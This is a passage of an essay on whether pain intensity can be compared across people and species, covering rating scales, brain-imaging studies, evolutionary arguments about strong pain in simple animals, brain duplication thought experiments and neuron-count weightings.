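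This assumes that supertasters don't also hear differently. Suppose a person feels sweetness at *t* times some standard intensity and loudness at *h* times some standard intensity. They will match the cola to a tone when the two feel equally strong, so the match depends only on the ratio *t* / *h*. Supertasters could have given the same answers if the cola tasted as sweet to them as to everyone else but tones sounded half as loud. That would be a strange coincidence, since hearing has no obvious connection with the ability to taste PROP. The assumption is reasonable for groups, in which differences in hearing should average out, but less safe for comparing two individuals.

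If all of a person's experiences were twice as strong, including tastes and tones, *t* and *h* would both double and the match would stay the same. But magnitude matching could detect a person whose pleasures and pains were all faint while neutral sensations such as loudness were normal. This person might match the pain of a broken leg to a very quiet tone. A rescaling therefore has to include neutral sensations to go undetected, provided people can compare the unpleasantness of a pain with the loudness of a tone. Morales's theory, on which all experiences share one kind of strength, implies that they can.

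Some researchers define the top of the scale as the strongest imaginable sensation of any kind, to try to get the benefit of matching without playing any tones. People then judge a taste or pain against their whole experience instead of against other tastes or pains. This probably reduces the stretching, but what people can imagine depends on what they have felt. Someone whose worst experience was a twinge might imagine something ten times worse and put that at the top of the scale.

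### Ratios of pain and prices for pain

Researchers have also argued about whether ratings of pain have meaningful ratios. In 1983, Donald Price and colleagues asked healthy volunteers and patients with chronic pain to rate brief contact heat of 43 to 51°C by marking a line. The ratings rose with temperature as a power function,

rating = *c* × *S*ⁿ,

where *S* measures the strength of the heat, with an exponent *n* of 2.1 for the intensity of the sensation and 3.8 for its unpleasantness. The curves were similar for patients and volunteers. They also predicted what people said when asked directly how many times stronger one heat felt than another, which Price and colleagues took as evidence that the marks formed a ratio scale.

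Two years earlier, W. Hall had challenged a similar claim about the pain words that Gracely and colleagues used. One reason for doubt is that people can give consistent numbers without judging ratios. When asked how many times stronger one pain is than another, they may instead judge how far apart the two feel and turn that distance into a number. Price found that ratings and ratio judgements agree, which is good evidence of consistency, but both might be based on the same habit of using numbers.

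If Price was right that the ratios are real, the exponent *n* describes how one person's pains compare with each other. Multiplying the intensity of all their pains by the same factor would change only the constant *c*, and only if their ratings rose too. A person with a higher *c* may feel more pain or may just mark the line further along. Price's patients also matched their chronic pain to a temperature that hurt as much, but this provides a common standard only if the same heat hurts everyone equally.

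The Lancaster and Zurich studies in *Improving numerical measures of human feelings* used money as the standard. Participants felt a painful stimulus, then repeatedly chose between 10 Swiss francs with no pain and a larger sum with the same pain again. If someone first accepted the pain at 20 francs, the price of the pain was 10 francs. The researchers carried out one randomly chosen decision, so participants had a reason to answer honestly. The table gives the effect sizes, which measure how clearly each method separated the group with more pain from the group with less. In the last study, both groups received the same heat, one after a painkilling cream and the other after a placebo.

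| Measure | Electric pulses (109 people) | Heat, 50°C or 48°C (115 people) | Cream (106 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, from a list of choices | 1.72 | 1.71 | 1.84 |
| Number from 0 to 10 | 0.45 | 0.57 | −0.49 |
| Mark on a plain line | 0.48 | 0.50 | −0.36 |
| Mark on a line with verbal labels | 0.18 | 0.45 | −0.52 |

The negative numbers mean that people with the real painkiller rated their pain as worse. Almost 96 per cent of participants in that study thought they had the placebo. The researchers suggest that people with the real cream expected to feel nothing, and gave high ratings when they felt something. Bartoshuk and others developed scales like the line with verbal labels to make comparisons between people fairer, but here the line did no better than a plain number.

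When 58 people felt heat of 48°C, their ratings ran from 5 to 100 after conversion to a hundred-point scale, but the prices they asked ran only from 2.50 to 10 francs. Perhaps they all felt much the same pain and used the rating scale differently. Or some may have felt the pain far more strongly but also got far more pleasure from what they could buy, so they asked for about the same sum as the others. A shared idea of a fair price for a few seconds of discomfort could also explain the narrow range of prices.

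### Pain ratings and brain activity

Brain scans may seem more promising because they don't depend on how people use words or money. In the 2003 experiment by Coghill, McHaffie and Yen, people who rated the same heat differently also differed in activity in parts of the cortex, but not in the thalamus, which relays signals from the body. AuntMinnie, a medical imaging news site, reports that the experiment had 17 healthy volunteers. Their ratings ran from about 1 to about 9 out of 10, and the six most sensitive had more cortical activity than the six least sensitive. In Wake Forest's *Brain imaging confirms that people feel pain differently* (2003), Coghill suggests that the spinal cord handles signals of damage in much the same way in everyone, and that the experience differs once the brain gets involved.

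Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues, including Coghill, tried to extend this result with a larger sample in *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity and underlying fMRI brain activation* (2022). They scanned 101 people while heating their skin to 48°C for ten seconds. Ratings again varied widely, from 0.07 to 10, with an average of 3.9. The heat strongly activated the expected brain areas, but the team found no relation between how active these areas were and how much pain people reported. They also tested a pattern of brain activity that earlier researchers had developed to detect pain, and its correlation with people's ratings was almost zero (0.002).

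The scanner was sensitive enough to detect small changes within a person, with activity differing clearly between heat of 47°C and 48°C. It also detected some differences between people, since those who rated a tone as louder had more activity in the auditory cortex. Painful cold gave the same negative result as heat in 73 people. The experiment differed from the 2003 one in some details, such as how long the heat lasted, but the larger study deserves more weight because the 2003 comparison of six people with six was much more likely to produce a chance result.

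Hoeppli and colleagues still think that people's ratings reflect real differences in pain. The groups with low, moderate and high ratings did not differ in anxiety, depression or the tendency to dwell on pain, so these traits probably did not distort the ratings. People who gave low ratings also needed a larger rise above 43°C before they reported more pain, which suggests that the groups differ in more than their choice of numbers. But the pattern partly reversed at the top of the range, where people who gave high ratings needed a larger drop from 49°C before they reported less unpleasantness, so sensitivity to small changes is not a simple guide to how strong a pain is.

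Electrical recordings have given a more positive result. In *Neural indicators of perceptual variability of pain across species*, Hu and Iannetti (2019) recorded brain waves from the scalps of 96 people as they received brief laser pulses at four energies. Most of the responses that tracked changes in a person's pain from pulse to pulse did not track differences in pain between people. The strongest of these had an average correlation of 0.61 with a person's own ratings, but a correlation of −0.09 across people.

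The exception was gamma oscillations, fast brain rhythms of roughly 70 to 90 cycles a second in this study. People with stronger gamma oscillations gave higher average pain ratings. The correlation was 0.29, which accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in ratings, and it fell to 0.24 when the researchers chose the frequencies and times based on earlier studies. In 107 other people, gamma oscillations did not predict which people rated sounds, lights or touches as stronger.

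The evidence from rodents comes mainly from an earlier study of rats, in which gamma oscillations also distinguished animals that reacted more to painful laser pulses from those that reacted less. The 12 rats that Hu and Iannetti added heard only sounds, which produced gamma oscillations in a different part of the brain. A marker that works in both humans and rats is useful, but rats can't report how much something hurts. The marker predicts their behaviour, which would be the same if the felt intensity of their pain were uniformly rescaled.

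Zhang, Geng and Hu (2025), in *Neural variability reliably encodes interindividual differences in the perception of pain intensity*, analysed six sets of brain-wave recordings from 633 people, including 27 patients with chronic nerve pain. They measured how much each person's brain response fluctuated over short periods. They also scored how well each person could tell a weaker pain from a stronger one, using the difference between the person's average ratings of the two. People whose fluctuations increased more between the weaker and the stronger stimulus had higher scores. The correlations were 0.43, 0.34 and 0.41 in the three main sets, which had 141, 111 and 114 people.

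These correlations are larger than the one for gamma oscillations, and the researchers found them again in separate samples. But they concern how well people tell pains apart, which is closer to Edgeworth's noticeable steps than to the strength of a pain. A person who rates two pains 3 and 5 gets the same score as one who rates them 7 and 9. Zhang and colleagues found similar results with a measure that depends less on how people use the scale. That makes it more likely that the brain signal reflects a real ability to tell pains apart, but a being could have this ability whether its pains were strong or faint.

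### Why calibrating on reports doesn't give a common unit

Even a scanner that predicted everyone's pain ratings perfectly would not show whether the same rating stood for the same strength of pain in two people. Suppose Ann and Ben each rate a burn at 8 out of 10, but Ann's 10 stands for a strength of 100 and Ben's for a strength of 1. If their ratings are proportional to strength, Ann's burn has a strength of 80 and Ben's a strength of 0.8. A scanner trained on ratings would give 8 for both, and researchers would count both predictions as correct.

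Suppose that some other brain signal did follow absolute intensity, so that it was a hundred times as large in Ann as in Ben. Researchers looking for a signal that matched people's ratings would find that it predicted them badly, and might discard it or divide each person's signal by that person's maximum. Either step would remove the difference they needed to find. A weak correlation between ratings and brain activity is therefore hard to interpret. The researchers may have measured the wrong activity, or the right activity may not match the ratings because people use the scale differently.

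Edgeworth quoted a rule from the psychologist Alexander Bain for judging other people's pleasures: "Accept identical objective marks as showing identical subjective states." This is a sensible starting point for human beings, because they have nearly the same genes, their nervous systems develop in the same way, and they have the same kinds of nerve fibres and brain areas for pain. If one person felt everything a hundred times as strongly as another, something would have to explain the difference. Ng similarly argues that doubts about comparing minds make more sense if each person has a soul than if feelings depend on the brain.

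Mutations in a single gene can leave someone unable to feel pain, so people with nearly identical genes can still differ greatly in what they feel. People who cannot feel pain are easy to identify because only pain is missing and their behaviour is unusual. A difference that affected all feelings equally would be easier to miss, particularly if it were twofold rather than a hundredfold.

Bain's rule also gives no clear answer when the objective marks disagree. Two of the people Hoeppli and colleagues scanned might have had similar brain activity but rated the heat at 1 and 9. Their brain activity would suggest that they felt about the same, even though their ratings would suggest that one suffered far more. Hoeppli and colleagues trust the ratings, and suggest that different brains may produce the same experience in different ways. If so, a brain measure that worked for one person might not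 work for another, and shared anatomy would be weaker evidence of shared intensity.

Researchers can sometimes do without a common unit. In a painkiller trial, they can randomly assign people to the drug or a placebo, so that each group contains about the same mix of people who feel pain strongly and people who feel it faintly. A difference in the groups' average ratings is then evidence that the drug works, even if a rating of 10 stands for different intensities in different people. A vet comparing two dogs has no such averages. If the dogs come from the same litter and have the same injury, their shared biology is a good reason to guess that they suffer about equally, but it doesn't measure either dog's suffering.

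## Whether natural selection would favour strong pain

A dog and a shrimp are far less alike biologically than two dogs from one litter. But if both feel pain, natural selection presumably shaped it in both, perhaps for the same purpose of keeping the animal out of harm. If only strong pain can do that, the shrimp's pain must be strong too, and evolutionary theory would give us information about absolute intensity that behaviour doesn't.

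### The case for strong pain in simple animals

Pain makes people drop hot pans and rest sprained ankles, and it seems to have similar effects in fish, crabs and insects, if they feel it. Some writers conclude that it must be intense in these animals as well. They argue that mild discomfort would not sustain the behaviour needed for survival, so selection should have produced intense pain in any nervous system that could support it.

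People who can't feel pain show how useful it is. In *The Greatest Show on Earth*, the biologist Richard Dawkins describes people with a rare genetic condition who get burns, broken bones, scratched eyeballs and untreated appendicitis. They also damage their joints because they don't shift position after sitting or lying still too long, and some set timers to remind themselves to move. Knowing that injury is bad is evidently a poor substitute for pain. But these people lack only pain, and their hunger, boredom and ambition are as strong as anyone's, so their injuries don't show what would happen to an animal whose feelings were all faint.

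Dawkins asks why pain has to hurt so much, when the brain could painlessly raise "a little red flag" to warn against repeating a mistake. He has no decisive answer, but suggests that an animal torn between conflicting urges would overrule a painless warning too easily. People sometimes override even real pain, as when torture victims endure it rather than betray their comrades. This is a good reason for pain to be stronger than competing urges, but weaker pain could be enough for an animal with weaker urges.

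The speed and violence of an animal's reactions add little to the case that selection would favour strong pain. Selection can make a shrimp quicker to flee from heat by lowering the temperature that triggers its escape, without making the heat feel any worse. And some escapes are reflexes, which need no feeling.

### More pain for slow learners

Dawkins (2011) suggests that less intelligent animals may be able to suffer more than clever ones, contrary to what most people assume. If pain exists to teach an animal not to repeat a harmful action, a clever species may need less of it, because it can work out what to avoid. An unintelligent species might need a "massive wallop of pain" to learn the same lesson. Dawkins concludes only that we have no general reason to think other animals feel pain less acutely than we do.

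A simple model of learning shows how this could work. Suppose that after each burn, an animal updates the pain it expects from touching some hot bait by the rule

new expectation = old expectation + *α* × (pain felt − old expectation),

where *α* is its learning rate, between 0 and 1. The burn hurts by 10, and the smell of the bait attracts the animal with a strength of 4. A quick learner with an *α* of 0.5 expects a pain of 5 after one burn, and stays away. A slow learner with an *α* of 0.1 expects a pain of only 1 after the first burn, and its expectation doesn't pass 4 until the fifth. If the burn hurt by 50, the slow learner would also stay away after one.

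If five burns would kill the animal, selection might favour stronger pain. But it might equally favour faster learning from the same pain, because the pain an animal expects after its first burn depends only on the learning rate *α* multiplied by the pain it felt. The example also assumes that the attraction of the bait is inborn. If the animal has to learn how good the bait is at the same slow rate, one meal worth 4 leads it to expect a pleasure of 0.4 and one burn leads it to expect a pain of 1, so it stays away without any extra pain. So even in this model, a slow learner needs pain that is strong only relative to its inborn attractions, which could themselves be faint.

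Rethink Priorities discusses a similar idea and calls it "entirely speculative", because learning may depend more on how regularly harm follows an action than on how much it hurts. The same report also notes, in the other direction, that an animal that lives for a few weeks has little time to use what it learns, and some researchers have speculated that short-lived animals are less sensitive to pain. Larvae that mostly die before adulthood might likewise have a narrower intensity range than adults of their species. This could matter on insect farms, which kill mealworms and black soldier flies before adulthood but raise crickets to maturity.

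### Which differences affect survival

Natural selection acts on differences in survival and reproduction, and scaling all of an animal's feelings by the same factor does not change its choices. A mutation that halved the intensity of everything an animal felt, and had no other effect, would therefore not affect how many offspring it had. The mutation would spread or die out by chance.

Dawkins holds that natural selection acts on the intensity of suffering only where it affects survival and reproduction. He imagines a gene that tranquillises a gazelle as a predator bites it. The gazelle dies either way, so selection wouldn't favour the gene, and Dawkins infers that gazelles probably die in horrible pain and fear. His argument explains why selection wouldn't dull a dying gazelle's feelings, but not how strong those feelings were to begin with.

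Prey animals also illustrate which differences selection can act on. Predators prefer injured prey, so prey species have evolved to show few signs of pain. Rethink Priorities points out that selection might have favoured animals that hid their pain or animals that felt less of it. Both would look equally healthy to predators. But an animal that felt less pain and as much hunger as before would also rest an injured leg less, and the leg might not heal, so selection could act on that difference. If two animals both hid their pain and one felt everything, including hunger, proportionally less intensely, selection could not act on the difference between them.

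Rethink Priorities argues that anyone who thinks insects have only extremely faint feelings must either deny that insects are motivated to act or explain how evolution separated intensity from motivation. On the relative view of motivation, faint feelings don't require such a separation, because an insect's stronger feelings still move it more than its weaker ones do, however they compare with a dog's.

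Competition for relative advantage can sometimes raise the absolute level of a trait. In Dawkins's example, a forest of 10-foot trees would catch about as much light as a forest of 100-foot trees and need far less wood. But a tree that grew to 11 feet would get more light than its neighbours and leave more offspring, so the whole forest grows taller over the generations. Pain and hunger also compete, for control of what an animal does, but they belong to the same body. If a mutation makes hunger overpower pain, the animal gets burnt and leaves fewer offspring. Competition between an animal's feelings is therefore no reason to expect them all to grow stronger.

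### The cost of strong feelings

A uniform rescaling might still affect survival if strong feelings put more strain on the body than weak ones. Severe pain can set off stress responses throughout the body, and if these last they may interfere with feeding, reproduction and immunity. Producing a strong feeling may also take more energy. If so, halving the intensity of all an animal's feelings would save resources, and selection could favour the weakest pain that still served its function.

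In *The Cruel Gene*, the philosopher Colin McGinn makes the opposite assumption, that pain has so little downside for genes that they can be "lavish" with it. He describes one possible downside in *Pain and Unintelligent Design*, where he imagines aliens much like us who feel far more pain, so that one who stubs a toe has to spend a week in bed. Rethink Priorities similarly argues that constant extreme feelings would distract an animal and impair its decisions. But McGinn's aliens stay in bed partly because nothing else they feel is strong enough to get them up. If their boredom and ambition were as extreme as their pain, they might get up despite the pain. The disadvantage of stronger pain is therefore clear when other feelings stay the same, but less clear when they intensify too.

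*A possible evolutionary function of pain and other affective dimensions*, by Shimon Edelman and colleagues, starts from the difficulty that motivation doesn't seem to require feelings. Engineers can build a learning machine with a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome, and the machine will pursue high scores whether or not it feels anything. Genetic Literacy Project's *Is there an evolutionary advantage to feeling pain?* (2021) summarises their answer, which is that pain is a burden on the animal, and that bearing it makes the choice of action more reliable. The idea comes from theories of honest signalling, in which a signal is trustworthy because it takes a lot of resources to produce. A sickly peacock, for example, can't grow a splendid tail.

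If Edelman and colleagues are right, pain would not work if it placed only a very small burden on the animal. Whether this implies strong pain depends on what the burden is. If it is how bad the pain feels, its size depends on the animal's other feelings. A pain of 0.1 is as great a burden for an animal whose greatest pleasure is 1 as a pain of 10 is for an animal whose greatest pleasure is 100. If the burden is energy use, the theory sets a minimum on how much energy the nervous system uses, and we would still need to know how strong a feeling that much energy produces.

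The resources that pain uses also depend on how often an animal feels it. Ng, who surveyed the students in Beijing, argued in 1995 that suffering should exceed enjoyment for the average wild animal. One reason he gave was that most wild animals have far more offspring than can survive, so the typical life is short and ends badly. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, updated the argument and corrected a mathematical mistake in it. Groff explains that the original intuition overlooked how selection should make each instance of suffering less severe when suffering is frequent, because frequent suffering uses more resources in total.

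A simplified version of the reasoning shows this. Suppose an animal fails *n* times for every success. Each success brings a pleasure of strength *E*, and each failure a pain of strength *S*. To motivate the animal, the difference between success and failure, *E* + *S*, has to be 12. Suppose also that the cost of a feeling is the square of its strength. The total cost is then

*E*² + *n*·*S*²,

which is lowest when *E* = *n*·*S*.

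| Failures per success | Pleasure of a success | Pain of each failure | Total pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| 11 | 11 | 1 | 11 |

With three failures per success, a pleasure of 9 for the success and a pain of 3 for each failure cost 81 + 27 = 108. A pleasure of 6 and pains of 6 would motivate the animal equally well but cost 36 + 108 = 144. As failure becomes more common, each failure hurts less, though total pain rises. Total pain equals total pleasure in every row only because the cost is the square of the strength.

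*Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* doubts that such arguments deserve much weight. It questions whether their assumptions are biologically plausible, points to chronic and maladaptive suffering, and denies that high infant mortality implies less suffering in long-lived species. Chronic pain is a serious difficulty for these arguments because people can hurt for years after an injury has healed, which we would hardly expect from a system that minimised costs.

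Even if selection does minimise the resources that feelings use, the model explains little about their absolute intensity. It explains why a difference of 24 would not evolve if 12 were enough, since doubling both feelings quadruples the resources they use. But these numbers measure only the resources the animal uses and how its feelings compare with each other, so a pain of 6 could be agony or a twinge.

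### Finer steps or a longer scale

As animals came to face more complicated choices, they needed more levels of feeling to rank their problems. Suppose an animal's pains run from 0 to 10 in steps of 1, and it would do better with a hundred levels instead of ten. Evolution could improve the animal's resolution by dividing the same scale into steps of 0.1, or widen its intensity range by keeping steps of 1 and extending the scale to 100. Both changes provide the same number of levels, but the second makes the animal's worst pain ten times as strong.

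A crab might have only two levels of bad feeling. It feels hunger and fear of a gull's shadow at level 5, and distress at drying out in the sun at level 10. When it is hungry and a gull flies over, the two feelings tie, and it sometimes leaves its burrow and gets eaten. Selection could correct this by raising the fear of gulls to 7, or by raising that fear to 10 and the distress of drying out to 15. Both changes would make the crab rank its three problems correctly, but only the second would make its worst feeling worse.

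Biologists who study the welfare of farmed animals have used this distinction to argue that intense pain is probably not the default in simple animals. A fly has few decisions to make, such as whether to escape, feed or adjust its posture, so it can manage with a few levels of feeling. If two mechanisms do the same job, selection should also favour the one that uses fewer resources. If very strong feelings take a lot of resources to produce, an animal that needs only three levels should have weak ones, such as 1, 2 and 3, rather than 30, 60 and 90.

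In principle, though, an animal could feel either nothing or agony, with nothing in between, and such a coarse scale might be easy to build. So the conclusion that a fly's feelings are weak depends almost entirely on the claim that intense pain takes more resources than mild pain. The evidence for that claim is mostly that nervous systems become more active, and presumably use more energy, as pain increases. Distinguishing more levels of pain also takes resources, because the animal needs circuits that can hold and compare slightly different signals.

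Schukraft, who wrote the Rethink Priorities report, guessed in his exchange with Plant that finer resolution is more efficient than a wider range. He cited the Weber-Fechner law, under which the smallest noticeable change is a fixed percentage of the starting level. An animal that can just notice a 10 per cent change in how bad it feels has about 24 steps between strengths of 1 and 10. It could double that number just by noticing changes of 5 per cent, whereas doubling it by widening the range would require pains as strong as 100.

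This makes Schukraft's guess plausible, though he called it speculation. The law describes how people notice changes in things like weight and brightness, and it may not apply to how animals compare their own feelings. Greater precision can also require many more cells. If a nervous system reduces noise by averaging the signals of many independent cells, it needs about four times as many to detect a change half as large. The guess also concerns only how a scale changes after it exists. The first animals that felt anything might have started with a scale that ran to 10 or to 100, and we could not infer which from a later preference for finer steps.

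A broader argument concerns when the benefits to an animal of feeling anything at all outweigh the drawbacks. In this argument, extreme pain is a further step that needs its own explanation. Feelings are most useful to an animal that has several possible responses to danger and lives long enough to learn from it. Hermit crabs may be an example, since they are less willing to abandon a good shell than a poor one when given an electric shock. This suggests that they compare competing motives, and perhaps that they feel something, but mild feelings would be enough for such comparisons.

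Extreme pain may benefit an animal more than milder pain does because it reliably overrides every other urge. A badly injured animal has to stop feeding, mating or defending its territory, however strong those urges are. But producing a strong signal takes energy, and the stress that comes with it can be harmful. Whether the benefit outweighs these drawbacks could depend on the species, since a circuit that uses a tiny part of a large brain's energy might use a large part of an insect's. However, pain only has to be stronger than hunger to override it, and it can be stronger without being strong in absolute terms. So although the need for an override is a good explanation of why some pains dominate an animal's behaviour, it does little to explain why they would be agony.

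### How much feeling a signal produces

If stronger pain takes more energy, biologists might be able to estimate the strength of an insect's pain from the energy its pain system uses, but they would need to know how intensity depends on energy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person's worst pain uses 100 of the brain's 1,000 units of energy, and an insect's worst pain uses 1 of its brain's 10 units. The insect's pain is a hundredth as strong as the person's if felt intensity is proportional to the energy used, but equally strong if intensity is proportional to the share of the brain's energy.

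As with firing rates, studies of one person's pains can't show which of these rules is right, because the amount and the share may rise together. Comparing people may not help either, since Hoeppli and colleagues found no link between reported pain and brain activity. Energy use might be more useful for comparing two closely related insects. If their nervous systems were almost identical but one insect used twice as much energy when injured, this would be some evidence that it felt more pain. It would not show whether either insect's pain was severe.

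*The value of consciousness*, by Moncoucy, Dolega and colleagues, gives another reason to doubt that the size of a signal fixes the strength of a feeling. They propose that feelings evolved as rough signals of what is good or bad for an animal, and that such a signal feels like something only when other systems in the brain process it. If they are right, the strength of a pain may depend on those systems as much as on the signal. A sensitive system could then produce a strong feeling from a small signal, just as a speaker can produce a loud sound from a faint radio signal. Pain might therefore be strong even if selection favoured a signal that uses few resources.

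The same researchers also question whether selection would keep feelings efficient. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* summarises their proposal that animals came to pursue pleasure and avoid pain for their own sake, which started a runaway process like the one that gives peacocks their tails. On their account, the process produced new behaviours and more sophisticated control, which persisted even though they sometimes harmed survival and reproduction. Feelings might therefore be stronger than efficiency requires, though a runaway process doesn't have to make them stronger.

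The argument for intense pain in simple animals assumes that pain must reach a certain absolute strength to make an animal act at all. The argument from resource use assumes that feelings grow stronger with the resources used to produce them, and at a similar rate in different species. If so, selection could limit how strong an animal's pain becomes, but biologists would need to know the rate to say where the limit lies. If the rate varies between species, a shrimp could be in agony even if selection had reduced its pain signals to the weakest that still worked.

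## Brain size, duplicated brains and comparisons between species

A person has about a million times as many neurons as a shrimp and might feel more because of it. Comparing the two animals can't test this, because their brains differ in almost every other way too. A thought experiment can change only the amount of brain. Suppose surgeons copy a woman's brain neuron for neuron and connect the copy to her body alongside the original. Both brains receive every signal from her senses, and a junction averages the commands they send to her muscles. The brains are always in the same state, so the average is what the original would have sent by itself. When she burns her hand, she pulls it away as fast and cries out as loudly as she would have before, but two brains are now processing the burn. There might be two pains, one pain twice as strong, or one pain just like before.

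### More pains or a stronger pain

Bostrom argues that two brains in the same state have two experiences, a thesis he calls Duplication. On the rival view, Unification, they have one experience with two physical bases. One of his arguments is moral. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, and torture would do no harm if the victim's exact brain state already existed somewhere else. The universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere, and Unification would imply that no one can cause any new pain.

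His other main argument is that Unification would weaken the evidence we get from observation. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers with faulty instruments get 3.1 kelvin, but far more get the right answer, which is why a reading of 2.7 is good evidence. Unification counts each kind of experience only once, however many brains have it, so the right readings would no longer outnumber the wrong ones.

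These are good reasons to reject Unification for brains in different galaxies. The woman's two brains share a body, so it is less obvious that they count as two. Bostrom tests this by imagining a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious mind, assuming for the argument that a computer can have one. Someone splits every part of the computer lengthwise with a layer of insulation, then pulls the halves apart to make two computers. The insulation doesn't change what happens in the wires, because no current was crossing the middle, but current can no longer avoid a blockage in one half by crossing into the other. Bostrom concludes that the second mind begins when the insulation goes in. Duplicating single components and immediately rejoining them would not create a second mind, because one logic gate is too simple to have an experience. He argues that some cases between these extremes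 involve a fractional number of experiences.

By this test the woman has two pains, because either brain could carry on without the other. Each pain is as strong as the one the burn would have caused in the original brain alone. The total amount of pain has doubled, but its absolute intensity has not. Similarly, a dentist who hurts two patients causes more pain than one who hurts a single patient, though neither patient's tooth hurts any more. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* also raises the possibility that pains of the same intensity might differ in how conscious they are. The badness of the burn could then depend on the number of pains and on how strong and how conscious each one is.

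Brian Tomasik, who writes about the suffering of animals and computer programs, suggests in *Which Computations Do I Care About?* (Reducing Suffering) that two versions of your brain deserve equal weight if you can't tell from the inside which one you are. This is plausible for a brain with slightly thicker wiring. But you couldn't tell from the inside if all your feelings had always been a hundredth as strong, so the rule gives the same weight to agony and to a pain a hundredth as intense. That conflicts with the view that absolute intensity is real and matters. The rule also doesn't help with the woman, because it compares minds without giving a way to count them.

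### Larger brains that respond less to each feeling

If the junction sent the woman's muscles the sum of the commands instead of the average, she would react twice as strongly to everything. An animal that evolved a larger brain would face a similar problem, and selection could correct it by weakening either the feelings or the response to each unit of feeling. One suggestion from the discussion of Schukraft's report on differences in intensity is that both would happen. If so, a larger brain would feel more than a smaller one while producing the same behaviour.

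The table shows the possibilities for four copies of a brain whose commands add up. The original brain had a pain of 1 and a reaction of 1.

| What selection weakens | Pain in each copy | Total pain | Response per unit of pain | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Only the pain | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the response | 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Both equally | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |

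Behaviour is the same in the last three rows, but total pain ranges from 1 to 4. With *N* copies, the total ranges from 1 to *N*. If selection weakens the pain and the response equally, the total is the square root of *N*, so a brain a million times as large would feel a thousand times as much pain.

The only support for the equal split is its symmetry, and the result changes with the number of stages. Suppose selection can weaken the bodily sensation, the unpleasantness that follows from it, and the response, all by the same factor. For a million copies, each factor is 100, since 100 × 100 × 100 is a million. The first two reductions both lower the unpleasantness, so its total across the copies is a million divided by 10,000, or 100, instead of 1,000.

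In the last row of the table, the total has doubled but each copy feels half as much as the original. If the copies are separate minds, the larger brain contains more pains, each of them milder. The total could be the intensity of one pain only if the copies form a single mind. So even if larger brains feel more in total, it doesn't follow that any mind in them suffers more intensely.

A human brain also differs from a million shrimp brains put together because its regions specialise, and most of them could not do on their own what a shrimp's brain does. A region that would be conscious in isolation may not have a separate mind when it is part of a larger brain. Carl Shulman, who has written about digital minds, guesses that if separate minds were joined into one, the combined mind would matter roughly as much as they did together. This is plausible if joining them destroys nothing, but it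 leaves open whether the combined mind would feel stronger pain than the separate minds did.

Surgeons have come close to the reverse operation. To control severe epilepsy, they sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of about 200 million fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Researchers can then show a patient the word TAXABLE so that TAX reaches only the left half and ABLE only the right. The patient says "TAX" while their left hand writes "ABLE". If such a patient has two minds and each feels a headache at full strength, then either the surgery doubled the amount of pain or the intact brain already contained two headaches. Both conclusions are hard to accept, and it is unclear what would happen if the surgeon cut only half the fibres. However, the experiment tests what information each half of the brain can use and doesn't show whether each half feels pain. Rethink Priorities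 is not convinced by proposals to count several subjects in one animal.

### Neuron counts

If duplication can't settle how feeling grows with brain size, someone could assume a simple formula and see what follows. One proposal is that intensity is proportional to the number of neurons raised to some power *k*:

intensity ratio = (neurons in animal ÷ neurons in a human)ᵏ

An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times the human figure of about 86 billion. Estimates for people range from 61 to 99 billion, and the last column treats this whole range as real variation between people.

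| *k* | Shrimp ÷ human | Elephant ÷ human | Person with most neurons ÷ person with fewest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.000000000001 | 9 | 2.6 |

The choice of exponent makes an enormous difference for the shrimp but hardly any for people. An estimate posted under *Discussions of P(sentience) of small animals miss the point* compares a programme for slaughtering farmed shrimp more humanely with the charity evaluator GiveWell's top recommendations. As the exponent falls from 2 to 0, the shrimp programme goes from about a millionth as cost-effective as those recommendations to more than a million times as cost-effective.

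People who lose some neurons don't seem to feel much less, but this is only weak evidence for some writers' view that brain size hardly matters. The last column shows that even with an exponent of 2, a person who lost 1 per cent of their neurons would feel only about 2 per cent less, which nobody would notice. Human brains are too similar in size for us to learn from them what happens when the number of neurons falls by a factor of a million.

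One argument for an exponent above 1, from the discussion of *Yes, shrimp matter*, is that two connected networks integrate far more information than they would separately. If consciousness depends on integrated information, a brain with twice the neurons could be more than twice as conscious. But integrating more information might make experiences more detailed without making them stronger.

In a chapter of Fischer's *Weighing animal welfare* (2024), a book on comparing well-being across species, Shriver evaluates the arguments for using neuron counts and rejects the counts as a general proxy. More neurons might let an animal evaluate its situation more finely, but Shriver sees no particular reason to expect this to widen its intensity range rather than add finer steps to the same range. The chapter also examines which measure of neurons best fits the reasons for counting them. The choice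 matters for the elephant, because most of its neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. A count limited to the parts of the brain that produce unpleasantness might rank the elephant below a human, but nobody can yet say exactly which neurons to include, or find their equivalents in a shrimp.

Counting the share of neurons that fire has a different problem. Suppose a brain has five pain neurons and two are firing. If a surgeon removes the three silent ones, the share jumps from 40 per cent to 100 per cent, though nothing that was happening in the brain has changed. If silent neurons can't affect what someone feels at that moment, the share can't determine how intense the pain is. A defender of shares can reply that later neurons are adjusted to the size of the group, so that two signals out of five produce a mild pain and two out of two produce a severe one. But then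 the intensity depends on how the later neurons are adjusted, which the surgeon hasn't altered.

The argument assumes that only what actually happens in a brain matters. Bostrom's wire example suggests otherwise, because the insulation creates a second mind purely by changing what could happen. If he is right, removing neurons that would have fired in other circumstances might affect experience, which makes the share harder to rule out.

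These disputes rest on a disagreement about what kind of thing pain is. If pain resembles a physical quantity such as electric charge, more tissue might well produce more of it. If its intensity is its role in the animal's life, such as how much of the animal's attention it takes up, an animal with a small brain can have a pain that fills that role completely. Critics of the second view object that a human the size of a galaxy would then suffer no more than anyone else. That consequence seems acceptable, since few people think a toothache hurts more in a taller person.

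### Welfare ranges from behaviour and physiology

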